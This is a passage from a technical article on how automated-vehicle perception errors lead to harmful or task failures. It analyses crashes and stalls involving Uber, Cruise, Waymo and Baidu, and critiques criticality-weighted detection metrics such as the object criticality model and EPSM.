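In all these formulas π<sup>H</sup>(x) is either 0 or 1. A run scores 1 whether the robot brushes a sleeve, crushes a hand or collides five times. The length of the run does not affect the score either. The simulated robot's runs lasted 100 seconds, so an hour holds 36 of them, and a Harmful Undependability of 5.47% would mean about two collisions an hour. With the Safety Function it would be about one every 400 hours, or one every few months of full-time work, which sounds poor even though the equivalent 0.007% sounds excellent.

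Reporting harm per hour or per mile accounts for differences in run length, but severity is harder to account for. A developer could replace the 0 or 1 with a severity score, and the same weighted sum would then give the expected severity per run. But many scratches could then count as much as one death, and someone would have to decide how many. The developer could instead report a separate rate for each class of injury, which would require a separate count for each class in every region. With a few hundred or even a few thousand tests, almost all the counts of fatal accidents would be zero.

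## How the same perception error can stop a vehicle or injure someone

The same detector error can have no effect in one situation and kill someone in another. The outcome depends on how long the error lasts, whether the object matters to the vehicle's path, how the planner reacts, whether a fallback exists and what other people on the road do.

### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian who is standing in its lane. It travels at speed v, has a clear view of her from distance R, needs a time τ to react once it has detected her, and then brakes at rate a. The longest miss after which it can still stop in time is

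$$t_{\max} = \frac{R - v\tau - v^2/2a}{v}$$

Here are some invented cases with a clear view from 50 metres and a reaction time of half a second:

| Speed | Braking | Distance needed to stop | Longest miss without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7 m/s² (dry road) | 9 m | 4.9 s |
| 50 km/h | 7 m/s² (dry road) | 21 m | 2.1 s |
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² (wet road) | 31 m | 1.4 s |
| 70 km/h | 7 m/s² (dry road) | 37 m | 0.7 s |

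A miss of one second has no consequence in the first three cases. In the fourth, the car hits her at about 33 km/h.

Never detecting a pedestrian is harmless if she stays on the pavement. But the planner has to act on where people will be, so detecting her correctly and predicting her path wrongly can be as dangerous as missing her. The planner can also respond to uncertainty by slowing down. The National Academies recommend this when a vehicle cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, because a closer view may make identification possible. If the object is a cardboard box, slowing down delays the vehicle by a few seconds. It becomes a task failure if the vehicle never identifies the object and never moves on.

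When the planner does nothing, a separate emergency brake or a human supervisor may still stop the car, or the pedestrian may jump back.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the vehicle's data that radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the vehicle hit her. The system tracked her until the impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

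| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. A test that only checked whether the system had detected something in the right place would have counted most of these outputs as correct.

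By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking. When the system detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the collision, only 22 metres were left.

The system then held back from emergency braking for another second. Uber had programmed this pause, called action suppression, to allow time for the system to check the hazard or the operator to take over, because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for nothing. The operator got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency would have cut the impact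 speed from 39 mph to under 20 if the brakes had reached that deceleration at once. But Uber also limited how abruptly braking could build up, and that limit alone would have removed most of that reduction.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency brake, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its brake active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The only fallback was the operator, who was streaming a television show and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash.

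After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

### False alarms that injure people

False alarms can endanger people, because needless hard braking can cause rear-end collisions. Other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the crash, though some of those collisions may have had nothing to do with braking. Uber's pause reflects a common rule of thumb that misses endanger people and false alarms only inconvenience them. But delaying the response to a possible false alarm could help prevent rear-end collisions as well as make the ride more comfortable.

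If two cars travel at 50 km/h and brake equally hard, a driver behind who takes one second to react needs a gap of about 14 metres. A false alarm that makes the front car brake therefore causes a collision if the gap is ten metres, but is only a nuisance if it is 20. When nobody is behind, the only effect is lost speed, which some of the measures discussed later include.

*ODI Resume* (NHTSA, 2024), which closed an investigation of the robotaxi company Cruise, gives some evidence of actual harm. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, counted 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian. These figures do not give a crash rate for false alarms, because the braking events include some in which braking was the right response.

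Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its vehicles because of unexpected braking. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) attributes the braking to wrong predictions of where a road user close behind would go, sensors that became less precise at very short range, and mistaken responses to a risk ahead. The company disagreed with the regulator's conclusion and said its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. That comparison may well be right, but the remaining events can still cause harm.

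Either kind of error can have any of the three outcomes:

| | No effect | Task failure | Harmful failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | A pedestrian behind a fence | A green arrow, so the car waits at the junction indefinitely | A pedestrian in the lane ahead |
| False alarm | A phantom object in a single image, which a confirmation step rejects | A cloud of steam that the car will not drive through | A phantom object that makes the car brake in front of a close cyclist |

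The rule of thumb is still partly true, because a miss removes the reason to brake, while a false alarm usually makes the vehicle more cautious, which is safe in most places. The rule becomes unreliable when developers use it to set a single threshold or delay for every street.

Some harmful failures do not interrupt the trip. In 2025 Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled its software because its vehicles had driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether the recall's software update worked, because most of the incidents came after it. Driving past a stopped school bus with flashing lights breaches a safety constraint, even if the passenger arrives on time and no child is near the bus.

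### The Cruise pull-over

An automated vehicle that cannot continue seeks a "minimal risk condition." Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the industry standard SAE J3016 requires only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal.

Koopman describes a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

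The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash, and Cruise (2024) released the findings along with a law firm's report. Exponent found that several errors had combined, with very different effects:

- **The label.** The software recognised the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently just before the impact. This made no difference to what the car did after the collision, because its response was the same for pedestrians and all other objects that were not vehicles.
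- **The position.** The software had her in the wrong place, so it concluded that something had hit the car from the side. After a side collision the car was supposed to pull over, whereas a correct finding would have triggered an emergency stop.
- **The map.** The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop. But the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software kept looking for a better place.

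Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving. A check on wheel rotation stopped the dragging. The woman's legs were obstructing a rear wheel, and the mismatch in rotation between the wheels put the car into a degraded mode that made it stop. Without that, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The check acted as a fallback, although nobody had designed it to find people under the car.

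Exponent and Koopman differ in emphasis on the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman notes that the robotaxi could have avoided it by starting to brake when the woman landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. The robotaxi sent the brake command half a second after she landed. It had also recorded the earlier collision, a few feet away, without treating it as a sign of danger. Exponent and Koopman agree about the second movement. Exponent writes that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

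Cruise recalled 950 cars, and Krisher (2023) reported that with the updated software they would remain stationary in similar cases.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Remaining stationary is a fail-safe response. A fail-safe system reacts to a failure by entering a state in which it can do no harm, as a saw does when its motor loses power. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, perhaps more slowly, long enough to reach a safe state. Aircraft need to be fail-operational because they cannot stop in mid-air, and even a drone that rejects every landing site must eventually land. A fail-operational car might have a second computer, power supply and set of sensors that can bring it to the next lay-by.

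Cars fall between the saw and the aircraft because they can stop almost anywhere, but not always safely. Pulling over gets a car out of traffic but requires working perception, and in San Francisco the car's perception system got the critical fact wrong.

Stopping in place can strand passengers in traffic, as happened on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted in Wuhan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026), some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. Police blamed a system malfunction and reported no injuries.

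According to a commentary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped them where they were, and several drivers then ran into the back of them. Baidu has not confirmed this. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not published a cause when service partly resumed in August. If the commentary is right, the perception software may have been working normally in every car.

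The commentary also describes a draft Chinese standard under which a vehicle must handle the situation with its own systems when communication or remote help fails. In effect, the standard requires fail-operational design.

Where a vehicle stops also matters, because stopping short of floodwater is a task failure, while stopping in it is dangerous for anyone inside. In April 2026 an empty Waymo vehicle drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 mph, and the company recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. The next month two more Waymo vehicles stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, as the Dallas Observer reported in *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

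### When many vehicles stop together

The regulator investigating Cruise also reviewed cases in which vehicles became immobile. It found that the risk depended heavily on where a vehicle stopped, and that none of the cases it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. On that evidence, stalls looked like task failures rather than harmful failures.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation came faster than staff could answer them. The vehicles correctly detected that the lights were out, but they relied on quick confirmation that staff could not always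 provide.

The number of vehicles matters so much because requests for help form a queue when they arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose 20 assistants each answer one request a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, hardly any vehicles wait. If 40 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 vehicles are waiting, and the newest will wait another 30 minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has for its fleet, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

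SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the 829 Waymo vehicles in the affected area stalled 1,593 times for more than two minutes each. In 96% of cases the vehicle eventually drove on, but in about 64 cases someone had to retrieve it. One stalled vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed crews on their way to two fires, and one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold, on a day when they received 40% more emergency calls than usual.

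The stalled vehicles also blocked each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that clearing such a jam may require moving certain vehicles first, which is difficult if the operator treats each vehicle as independent.

Almost all of these stops, counted individually, were task failures. The stop in front of the ambulance was a harmful failure, whether or not the patient came to harm, because it violated a constraint that any city would impose, "never block an emergency vehicle". The vehicle may have behaved the same way in both cases.

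Waymo responded by giving its vehicles information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the company's precautionary checks, so there may be nobody to correct a vehicle that misjudges a junction. The change could therefore increase harmful failures while reducing task failures, and measuring these effects would require counting the two kinds of failure separately.

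The problem persisted in 2026, when the regulator NHTSA issued a call to action, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, about a pattern of driverless vehicles entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. In the accompanying letter, NHTSA rejects the defence that such scenes are rare edge cases and calls the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system can work exactly as designed and still be inadequate.

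### Can a component have harmful failures at all?

These incidents support a serious objection to measuring harmful failures of a learned component, which is that harm is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. The labels in Tempe would probably have led to a hard stop if the Volvo's automatic braking had been enabled, and an attentive operator might also have prevented the collision. If either had prevented it, the woman would have survived even though the network's outputs were the same. Uber's system also reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise vehicle. The same difficulty arises in hardware with Lundteigen's valve, which is dangerous or safe depending on what it is for.

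A detector's rate of harmful failures depends on the rest of the system, just as its failure probability holds only for stated operating conditions. Engineers can specify that system, including the vehicle's speed, its brakes, its fallbacks and the hazards that count, and measure the detector against that description. Safety engineering already works from the system to its components. The National Academies describe a process that begins with a system's hazards and derives software requirements from them.

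Suppose the developers of the car from the beginning of this section replay 1,000 recorded approaches to a pedestrian in the lane. The detector misses the pedestrian for more than 2.1 seconds in three of them and for between 0.7 and 2.1 seconds in another 40. If the car drives at 50 km/h on dry roads and has no other fallback, three approaches contain a harmful error, or 0.3%. At 70 km/h, all 43 do, or 4.3%, assuming that the misses last just as long. Each rate is correct for the system it describes, even though the detector and the recordings are the same.

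With this answer, developers have to recalculate the rate whenever they change the planner, the brakes or the speed limit, and a supplier who sells one detector to five carmakers needs five rates. A bigger problem is that the rate can include only the harms that someone thought to put on the list of hazards. Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and Cruise's software had no adequate way to recognise a person under the car. A test of one vehicle at one dark traffic light would have missed the queue in San Francisco. For a fleet, the stated system therefore has to include the remote staff and the number of vehicles that depend on them.

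## Weighting detection errors by how dangerous the object is

Replaying a detector's mistakes against a car's speed and brakes takes work, and the resulting rate holds for only one design. It takes less work to score the detector on recorded scenes as usual but give dangerous objects more weight. Each object's weight is its criticality, a score for how much it matters to safety in that situation.

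Average precision doesn't weight detection errors by how dangerous the object is. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) gives the example of two cars, one heading straight for the automated vehicle and the other driving away from it at a higher speed. Other things being equal, missing either car lowers average precision by the same amount, because the calculation uses an object's position only to decide whether a detection matches it and doesn't use velocity.

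### Three scores for each object

Ceccarelli and Montecchi's object criticality model treats the automated vehicle as standing still and works with every other object's velocity relative to it. If neither changes velocity, the object moves along a straight line. The model then needs three quantities: the object's present distance d, the distance r at which it will pass closest to the vehicle, and the time t until it gets there. Each becomes a score between 0 and 1:

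$$\kappa_d = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d^2}{D_{\max}^2}\right) \qquad \kappa_r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{r^2}{R_{\max}^2}\right) \qquad \kappa_t = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{t^2}{T_{\max}^2}\right)$$

The user chooses the three limits D<sub>max</sub>, R<sub>max</sub> and T<sub>max</sub>, beyond which a score is zero. The object's criticality combines the three scores:

$$\kappa = 1 - (1 - \kappa_d)(1 - \kappa_r)(1 - \kappa_t)$$

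Reliability engineers use the same formula for the probability that at least one of three independent parts works, although the scores here are not probabilities. The result is never lower than the highest of the three scores, and it is 1 if any of them is 1.

Here are two invented cars, scored with limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, which Ceccarelli and Montecchi use in one of their illustrations:

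| | Near car | Score | Distant car | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance now | 10 m | 0.89 | 25 m | 0.31 |
| Closest approach | 1 m | 1.00 | 15 m | 0.44 |
| Time until then | 2 s | 0.94 | 5 s | 0.61 |
| Criticality | | 1.00 | | 0.85 |

The model measures distances between the centres of the vehicles, so a closest approach of one metre is a collision. The distant car will never come closer than 15 metres, yet its criticality is 0.85, because the formula can combine three middling scores into a high one. An object at 70% of all three limits gets 0.88, and one at 90% still gets 0.47.

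The model can also rate an object too low. One example is a car driving 25 metres ahead in the same lane at exactly the same speed as the automated vehicle. Because the relative velocity is zero, the model sets the closest-approach and time scores to zero, and only the distance score of 0.31 remains. On a motorway, that car matters far more than one passing 15 metres away. Its criticality stays at 0.31 if the car ahead is very slightly faster, because the model treats it as moving away, but jumps to 1 if it is very slightly slower, because its relative path then leads straight to the automated vehicle. A tiny error in measured speed can therefore more than triple the weight.

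### Charging false alarms to reliability and misses to safety

The model uses weighted versions of precision and recall. Reliability-weighted precision, P<sub>R</sub>, penalizes false positives, and safety-weighted recall, R<sub>S</sub>, penalizes misses. Ceccarelli and Montecchi base this division on the standard definitions of reliability and safety. A falsely detected car interrupts the service by making the vehicle brake unnecessarily, while a missed car can lead to a crash. P<sub>R</sub> therefore roughly covers the errors that tend to cause task failures, and R<sub>S</sub> those that tend to cause harmful failures.

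The division is only approximate. A phantom detection that makes the car brake in front of a cyclist following closely can injure someone, but it would lower P<sub>R</sub> and leave R<sub>S</sub> unchanged.

In the formulas, κ is the true criticality, calculated from the labelled position and velocity, and κ′ is the criticality predicted from the detector's own estimates. TP stands for correct detections, FP for false positives and FN for misses:

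$$P_R = \frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa}{\sum_{TP}\kappa' + \sum_{FP}\kappa'} \qquad R_S = \frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa'}{\sum_{TP}\kappa + \sum_{FN}\kappa}$$

Both measures have a maximum of 1. If a scene contains only the near and the distant car, a detector that finds only one of them has an ordinary recall of 0.50, whichever it finds. Its R<sub>S</sub> is 1.00/1.85, or 0.54, if it finds the near car and estimates its motion correctly, and 0.85/1.85, or 0.46, if it finds the distant car. The weighting favours the safer detector by only 0.08, even though the other one missed a car two seconds from a collision.

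A more serious problem is that R<sub>S</sub> has predicted criticality in its numerator. Suppose two objects each have a true criticality of 0.5. The detector finds one of them but misjudges its position or speed, so that its predicted criticality is 1.0, and misses the other entirely. Then

$$R_S = \frac{1.0}{0.5 + 0.5} = 1$$

This is a perfect safety score for a detector that missed half of the danger. P<sub>R</sub> falls to 0.5, so the two scores together do reveal a problem, but it looks like excessive caution rather than a miss. Underrating an object can likewise hide a false alarm. If a detector finds an object of criticality 1.0, rates it 0.5 and also reports a nonexistent object rated 0.5, then P<sub>R</sub> is 1. One remedy for R<sub>S</sub> would be to credit each detected object with the smaller of its true and predicted criticality. Underrating a dangerous object would still lower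 the score, but overrating one could no longer offset a miss.

Critical Average Precision summarizes the two measures the way average precision summarizes ordinary precision and recall. Its value depends on the choice of the three limits.

### Nine detectors and 1,500 settings

Ceccarelli and Montecchi applied the model to nuScenes, a large collection of labelled driving scenes. They ran nine published detectors, two using cameras and seven using lidar, on 150 sequences of 20 seconds each, and counted only cars within 50 metres. They tried 1,500 settings, combining ten values for each of the two distance limits with 15 for the time limit. For each setting, they ranked the detectors and compared the result with their ranking by average precision.

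The rankings differed in 567 settings when a detection had to lie within 0.5 metres of the real car's centre, and in 1,425 when 4 metres was close enough. These counts alone do not make a strong case against average precision, because a ranking counts as different even if only two adjacent detectors swap places, and the detectors that swapped had very close scores. The table compares REG1.6, the detector with the highest average precision, with SSNREG, which overtook it. The settings shown are among those that changed the ranking most.

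| Matching limit | Average precision, REG1.6 | Average precision, SSNREG | Critical Average Precision, REG1.6 | Critical Average Precision, SSNREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.7895 | 0.7903 |
| 1 m | 0.837 | 0.835 | 0.8769 | 0.8806 |
| 2 m | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.8837 | 0.8912 |
| 4 m | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.9264 | 0.9293 |

None of these gaps exceeds 0.008. At a matching limit of 2 metres, REG1.6 fell from first place to fourth, but the detectors in second, third and fourth place scored 0.8839, 0.8838 and 0.8837. The study gives no margins of error, so we cannot tell whether such an order would hold on another 150 sequences. The rankings did not change where the differences were large. The two camera detectors came last by either measure in all four settings, and at 0.5 metres the better of them had a Critical Average Precision of 0.27, against 0.75 for the weakest lidar detector.

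The study shows that the choice between similar detectors can depend on the weighting, but not that the weighted ranking picks the safer one. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say they did not set out to prove any of the detectors safe.

The weighted measures show more clearly how much reliability is lost in reaching a given level of safety. When a developer lowers SSNREG's confidence threshold to find nearly every car, its ordinary precision soon falls sharply. But with a matching limit of 1 metre, some settings keep P<sub>R</sub> above 0.8 even when R<sub>S</sub> is 0.9 or more. This is encouraging if the cars given less weight really were irrelevant. However, they were also mostly distant cars, which are harder to detect, so almost any weighting by distance would improve the figures.

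### Justifying the weights

The limits strongly affect the score, and the model does not determine them. Ceccarelli and Montecchi examined the effect of the limits most closely on two detectors, one good and one poor. Both scored highest with limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds, under which few cars count as dangerous. A supplier allowed to choose the limits could therefore pick ones that raise its detector's score. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say that the application's requirements should determine the limits, and that limits this small may be impractical.

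Some of the numbers could be calculated from physics. The car discussed earlier needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road and 37 metres from 70 km/h, so a distance limit of 30 metres may suit the first speed but not the second. A pedestrian walking fast, at 2.8 metres per second, covers 5.6 metres in two seconds, so the closest-approach limit should allow a margin at least that wide. The shape of the curve between 0 and the limit is harder to justify. The parabola makes criticality fall slowly near the vehicle and quickly further out, which is plausible, but many other curves are plausible too.

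Simpler measures have the same difficulty. The oldest and most common is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, Teufel et al., 2025) reports that the thresholds below which researchers call an object critical range from 1 to 4 seconds. For a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary object, these correspond to distances of 14 to 56 metres. With the one-second threshold, a pedestrian standing 18 metres ahead would not be critical, although the car could no longer stop in time.

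The common measures also disagree about which objects are critical. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them on about 5.5 million labelled objects from simulated traffic, much of it leading to crashes. Time to collision flagged only 8% of the critical objects, though 99% of the objects it flagged were critical. Time to accident, a related measure, flagged 97% of the critical objects, but 92% of the objects it flagged were not critical. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.09 to 0.35.

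These figures depend on what "critical" means, and there is no standard definition. The researchers made their own labels, partly by combining three of the existing measures and partly by working out which objects could reach the vehicle's path. A classifier they trained on positions, velocities and similar data reached an F1 score of 0.94. But the labels came from rules applied to much the same data, so the classifier mainly learned to reproduce the rules, including any errors in how they rate danger.

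### Adding the severity of a collision

The object criticality model doesn't account for the type of object the detector missed, so a pedestrian and a lorry with the same position and velocity have the same criticality. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a conference in 2020) includes the likely injury in its metric.

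Their score starts from ordinary measures of how many objects the detector finds and how precisely it locates them. They then predict whether each missed object will come too close within the vehicle's braking time plus 10%. If so, the expected collision speed and the type of road user determine a factor: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. They multiply each image's score by the lowest factor in that image. Late detection also lowers the score, to zero if the delay exceeds the braking time.

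Researchers took a recorded street scene and increased the speeds to create a hypothetical collision. A detector found five of the nine objects in the scene and reported none that weren't there, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. Its safety score was 0 because one of the objects it missed was a cyclist on a collision course. That score is reasonable for this image, but the detector would also have scored 0 if it had missed three such cyclists, or if it had found every object except this one.

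Volk and colleagues then compared three detectors on real recordings from KITTI, a German dataset, and on simulated roads. On KITTI, Faster R-CNN had a higher mean average precision than YOLOv3, 0.64 against 0.51, but a slightly lower safety score, 0.46 against 0.48. On a simulated motorway, the third detector, RRC, found only 4% of the objects but had the best safety score, 0.19, because it found more of the relevant ones than the others did. All three safety scores on the motorway were in the lowest class, "insufficient".

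The results for a simulated country road are harder to accept. RRC found 14% of the objects there and scored 0.79, which counts as "very good". The published formula averages two measures, one of which could not exceed 0.14 in this case and the other of which cannot exceed 1, so the score should have been at most 0.57. The calculation probably left out a distant object as irrelevant, a step described in the text but missing from the formula.

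### A joint score for objects and lanes

Some of the same researchers have since proposed a replacement that scores object and lane detection together (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, *EPSM*, 2025). They combine the two because a missed car in the next lane becomes more dangerous if the vehicle is also wrong about where its own lane ends.

The method multiplies each object's criticality by its severity, both between 0 and 1. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. Assuming the model takes speeds in km/h, a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h gets a severity of 0.64, and an 80-year-old gets 0.74. The model puts the 80-year-old's risk of death at 29%, but the top severity band covers only risks above 50%.

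The object score compares these products, w, with the criticalities, c:

$$S_{\text{obj}} = 1 - \frac{16w_0 + 4w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}{16c_0 + 4c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}$$

The score is meant to give the worst miss 16 times the normal weight and the second worst four times, so that many easy detections cannot outweigh them. This only works if objects are sorted from most to least dangerous (the paper has the opposite order, presumably by mistake) and a detected object has w = 0. Suppose a detector misses one object with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9, and finds nine others with a criticality of 0.2 each. The score is 1 − 14.4/18.4, or 0.22. With equal weights it would be 0.68. The first figure seems closer to the truth, but the researchers don't explain how they chose 16 and 4, and other weights could give any score in between.

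A second formula combines the object score with a lane score, again giving more weight to the lower one. If the object score is 0.9 and the lane score is 0.2, the result is 0.30 rather than the average of 0.55. A final adjustment raises or lowers this result, depending on whether a missed object is in the lane the vehicle has identified as its own.

The researchers tested EPSM on 159 simulated crash scenarios with 4,995 frames. To control the mistakes, they used statistical models of imperfect sensors instead of real detectors. The mean F1 score for objects was 0.974, while the mean EPSM was 0.552. Much of that gap comes from the lanes, since the object score alone averaged 0.697. Volk and colleagues' older score averaged 0.510 on the same scenarios. In one scenario, the sensor model never detected a car approaching from the left. As that car came closer, the object score fell from 0.74 to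 0.04 over 28 frames, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

That scenario is good evidence that F1 can hide a fatal miss. The averages are less informative, because a score of 0.552 has no meaning without a scale, and there is no agreed scale. Volk and colleagues call the range from 0.4 to 0.6 "good, low probability of minor injuries". EPSM describes the injuries in the same way for that range but calls it "bad".

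### Whether the scores predict harm

Nobody has shown that the object criticality model, Volk and colleagues' score or EPSM predicts real injuries or collisions. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) observe in *Object criticality for safer navigation* that work on such measures rarely demonstrates a gain in safety. They looked for such a gain by checking how far the path a planner chooses using the detector's output departs from the path it would choose with perfect information.

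Removing reports with low criticality helped. For one detector, the median departure from the ideal path fell from 22.7 to 9.0 on the measure's own scale. Keeping every report with high criticality, even when the detector was unsure, was intended to avoid dangerous misses but made the median slightly worse, at best 27.3, because many of the extra reports were phantoms. In one example, it recovered a bus that the detector would otherwise have discarded, and the planned path improved. The test covered only ten sequences, and a small departure from the ideal path can be more dangerous than a large one.

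Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi made the comparison on more scenes in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2024). They combined P<sub>R</sub> and R<sub>S</sub> into one figure and correlated it with the same planner measure. Across 894 ordinary scenes the correlation was only 0.21. It rose to 0.58 when they deleted correct detections near the vehicle and kept only scenes with four cars or fewer. Both measures therefore respond to gross errors close to the vehicle, but they often give different results in ordinary scenes, and the correlations don't show which is wrong. In one scene, deleting the detection of the closest car made the planner's path slightly better.

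Checking a score against collisions is a more direct test. At least one newer score, from *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), has passed a version of this test that used collision rates in simulated driving. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead measures the effort needed to avoid a collision after each error.

The best evidence on weighting itself comes from *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), which tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car, drove each along 36 city routes and counted the collisions. Plain average precision already had a correlation of 0.903 with the number of collisions (ignoring the sign, since cars with better detectors crash less). Weighting each object by the inverse of its distance, a much simpler rule than any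 of those above, raised this to 0.955.

The improvement may be due to chance. With 16 detectors, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.903 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, and the 16 were eight designs, each at two stages of training. All 16 were tested with the same planner. The weighting also made average precision a poorer predictor of the simulator's overall driving score, which includes how much of the route the car completes. Schreier and colleagues attribute this to cars that drive defensively, which do well on the weighted measure but complete less of the route.

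## Measuring perception errors by the braking, steering and collisions they cause

An engineer cannot tell from a criticality score of 0.85, which has no unit, how hard the car would have to brake because of an error or whether it would hit anything. Researchers have tried to measure these consequences more directly. Some calculate the braking or steering an error would require, some compare a planner's plans with and without the error, and others run the car in a simulator and count the collisions.

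### Braking and steering demand

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, by Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, uses different measures for phantom objects and for missed ones. Suppose a detector reports a phantom at distance R, moving at speed v<sub>o</sub> in the same direction as the car. The car travels at speed v and needs a time τ to react. The braking that would just avoid a collision, if the phantom were real, is

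$$a = \frac{(v - v_o)^2}{2\,[R - (v - v_o)\,\tau]}$$

If a car travelling at 8 metres per second falsely detects a stationary object 25 metres ahead and reacts in 0.3 seconds, it covers 2.4 metres before it brakes. To stop in the remaining 22.6 metres, it must decelerate at 8² / (2 × 22.6), or about 1.4 m/s², which is gentle braking.

False Speed Reduction (FSR) multiplies the average braking a phantom object requires by the time the phantom lasts. In one nuScenes recording, a phantom stayed in front of the car for 19 seconds and required at most 1.6 m/s² of braking, but its FSR was 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. FSR can therefore rank long, mild braking above short, hard braking. A phantom that required about 1.5 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while one that required 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 m/s. That order may be right for a passenger in a hurry, but the shorter phantom is more likely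 to cause a rear-end collision.

For a missed object, the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment during the miss, up to a cap of 10 m/s². The calculation allows for the object's own acceleration a<sub>o</sub>, which is negative if the object is braking. Kaul and colleagues solve their equations numerically, but for an object that the car is closing in on, they reduce to

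$$a = \frac{w^2}{2g} - a_o$$

where g is the gap that remains after the reaction time and w is the closing speed at that moment. Suppose a car at 20 m/s misses another car 15 metres ahead that travels at 15 m/s. If the other car keeps its speed, the demand is 0.9 m/s². If it brakes at 2 m/s², the demand rises to 3.2.

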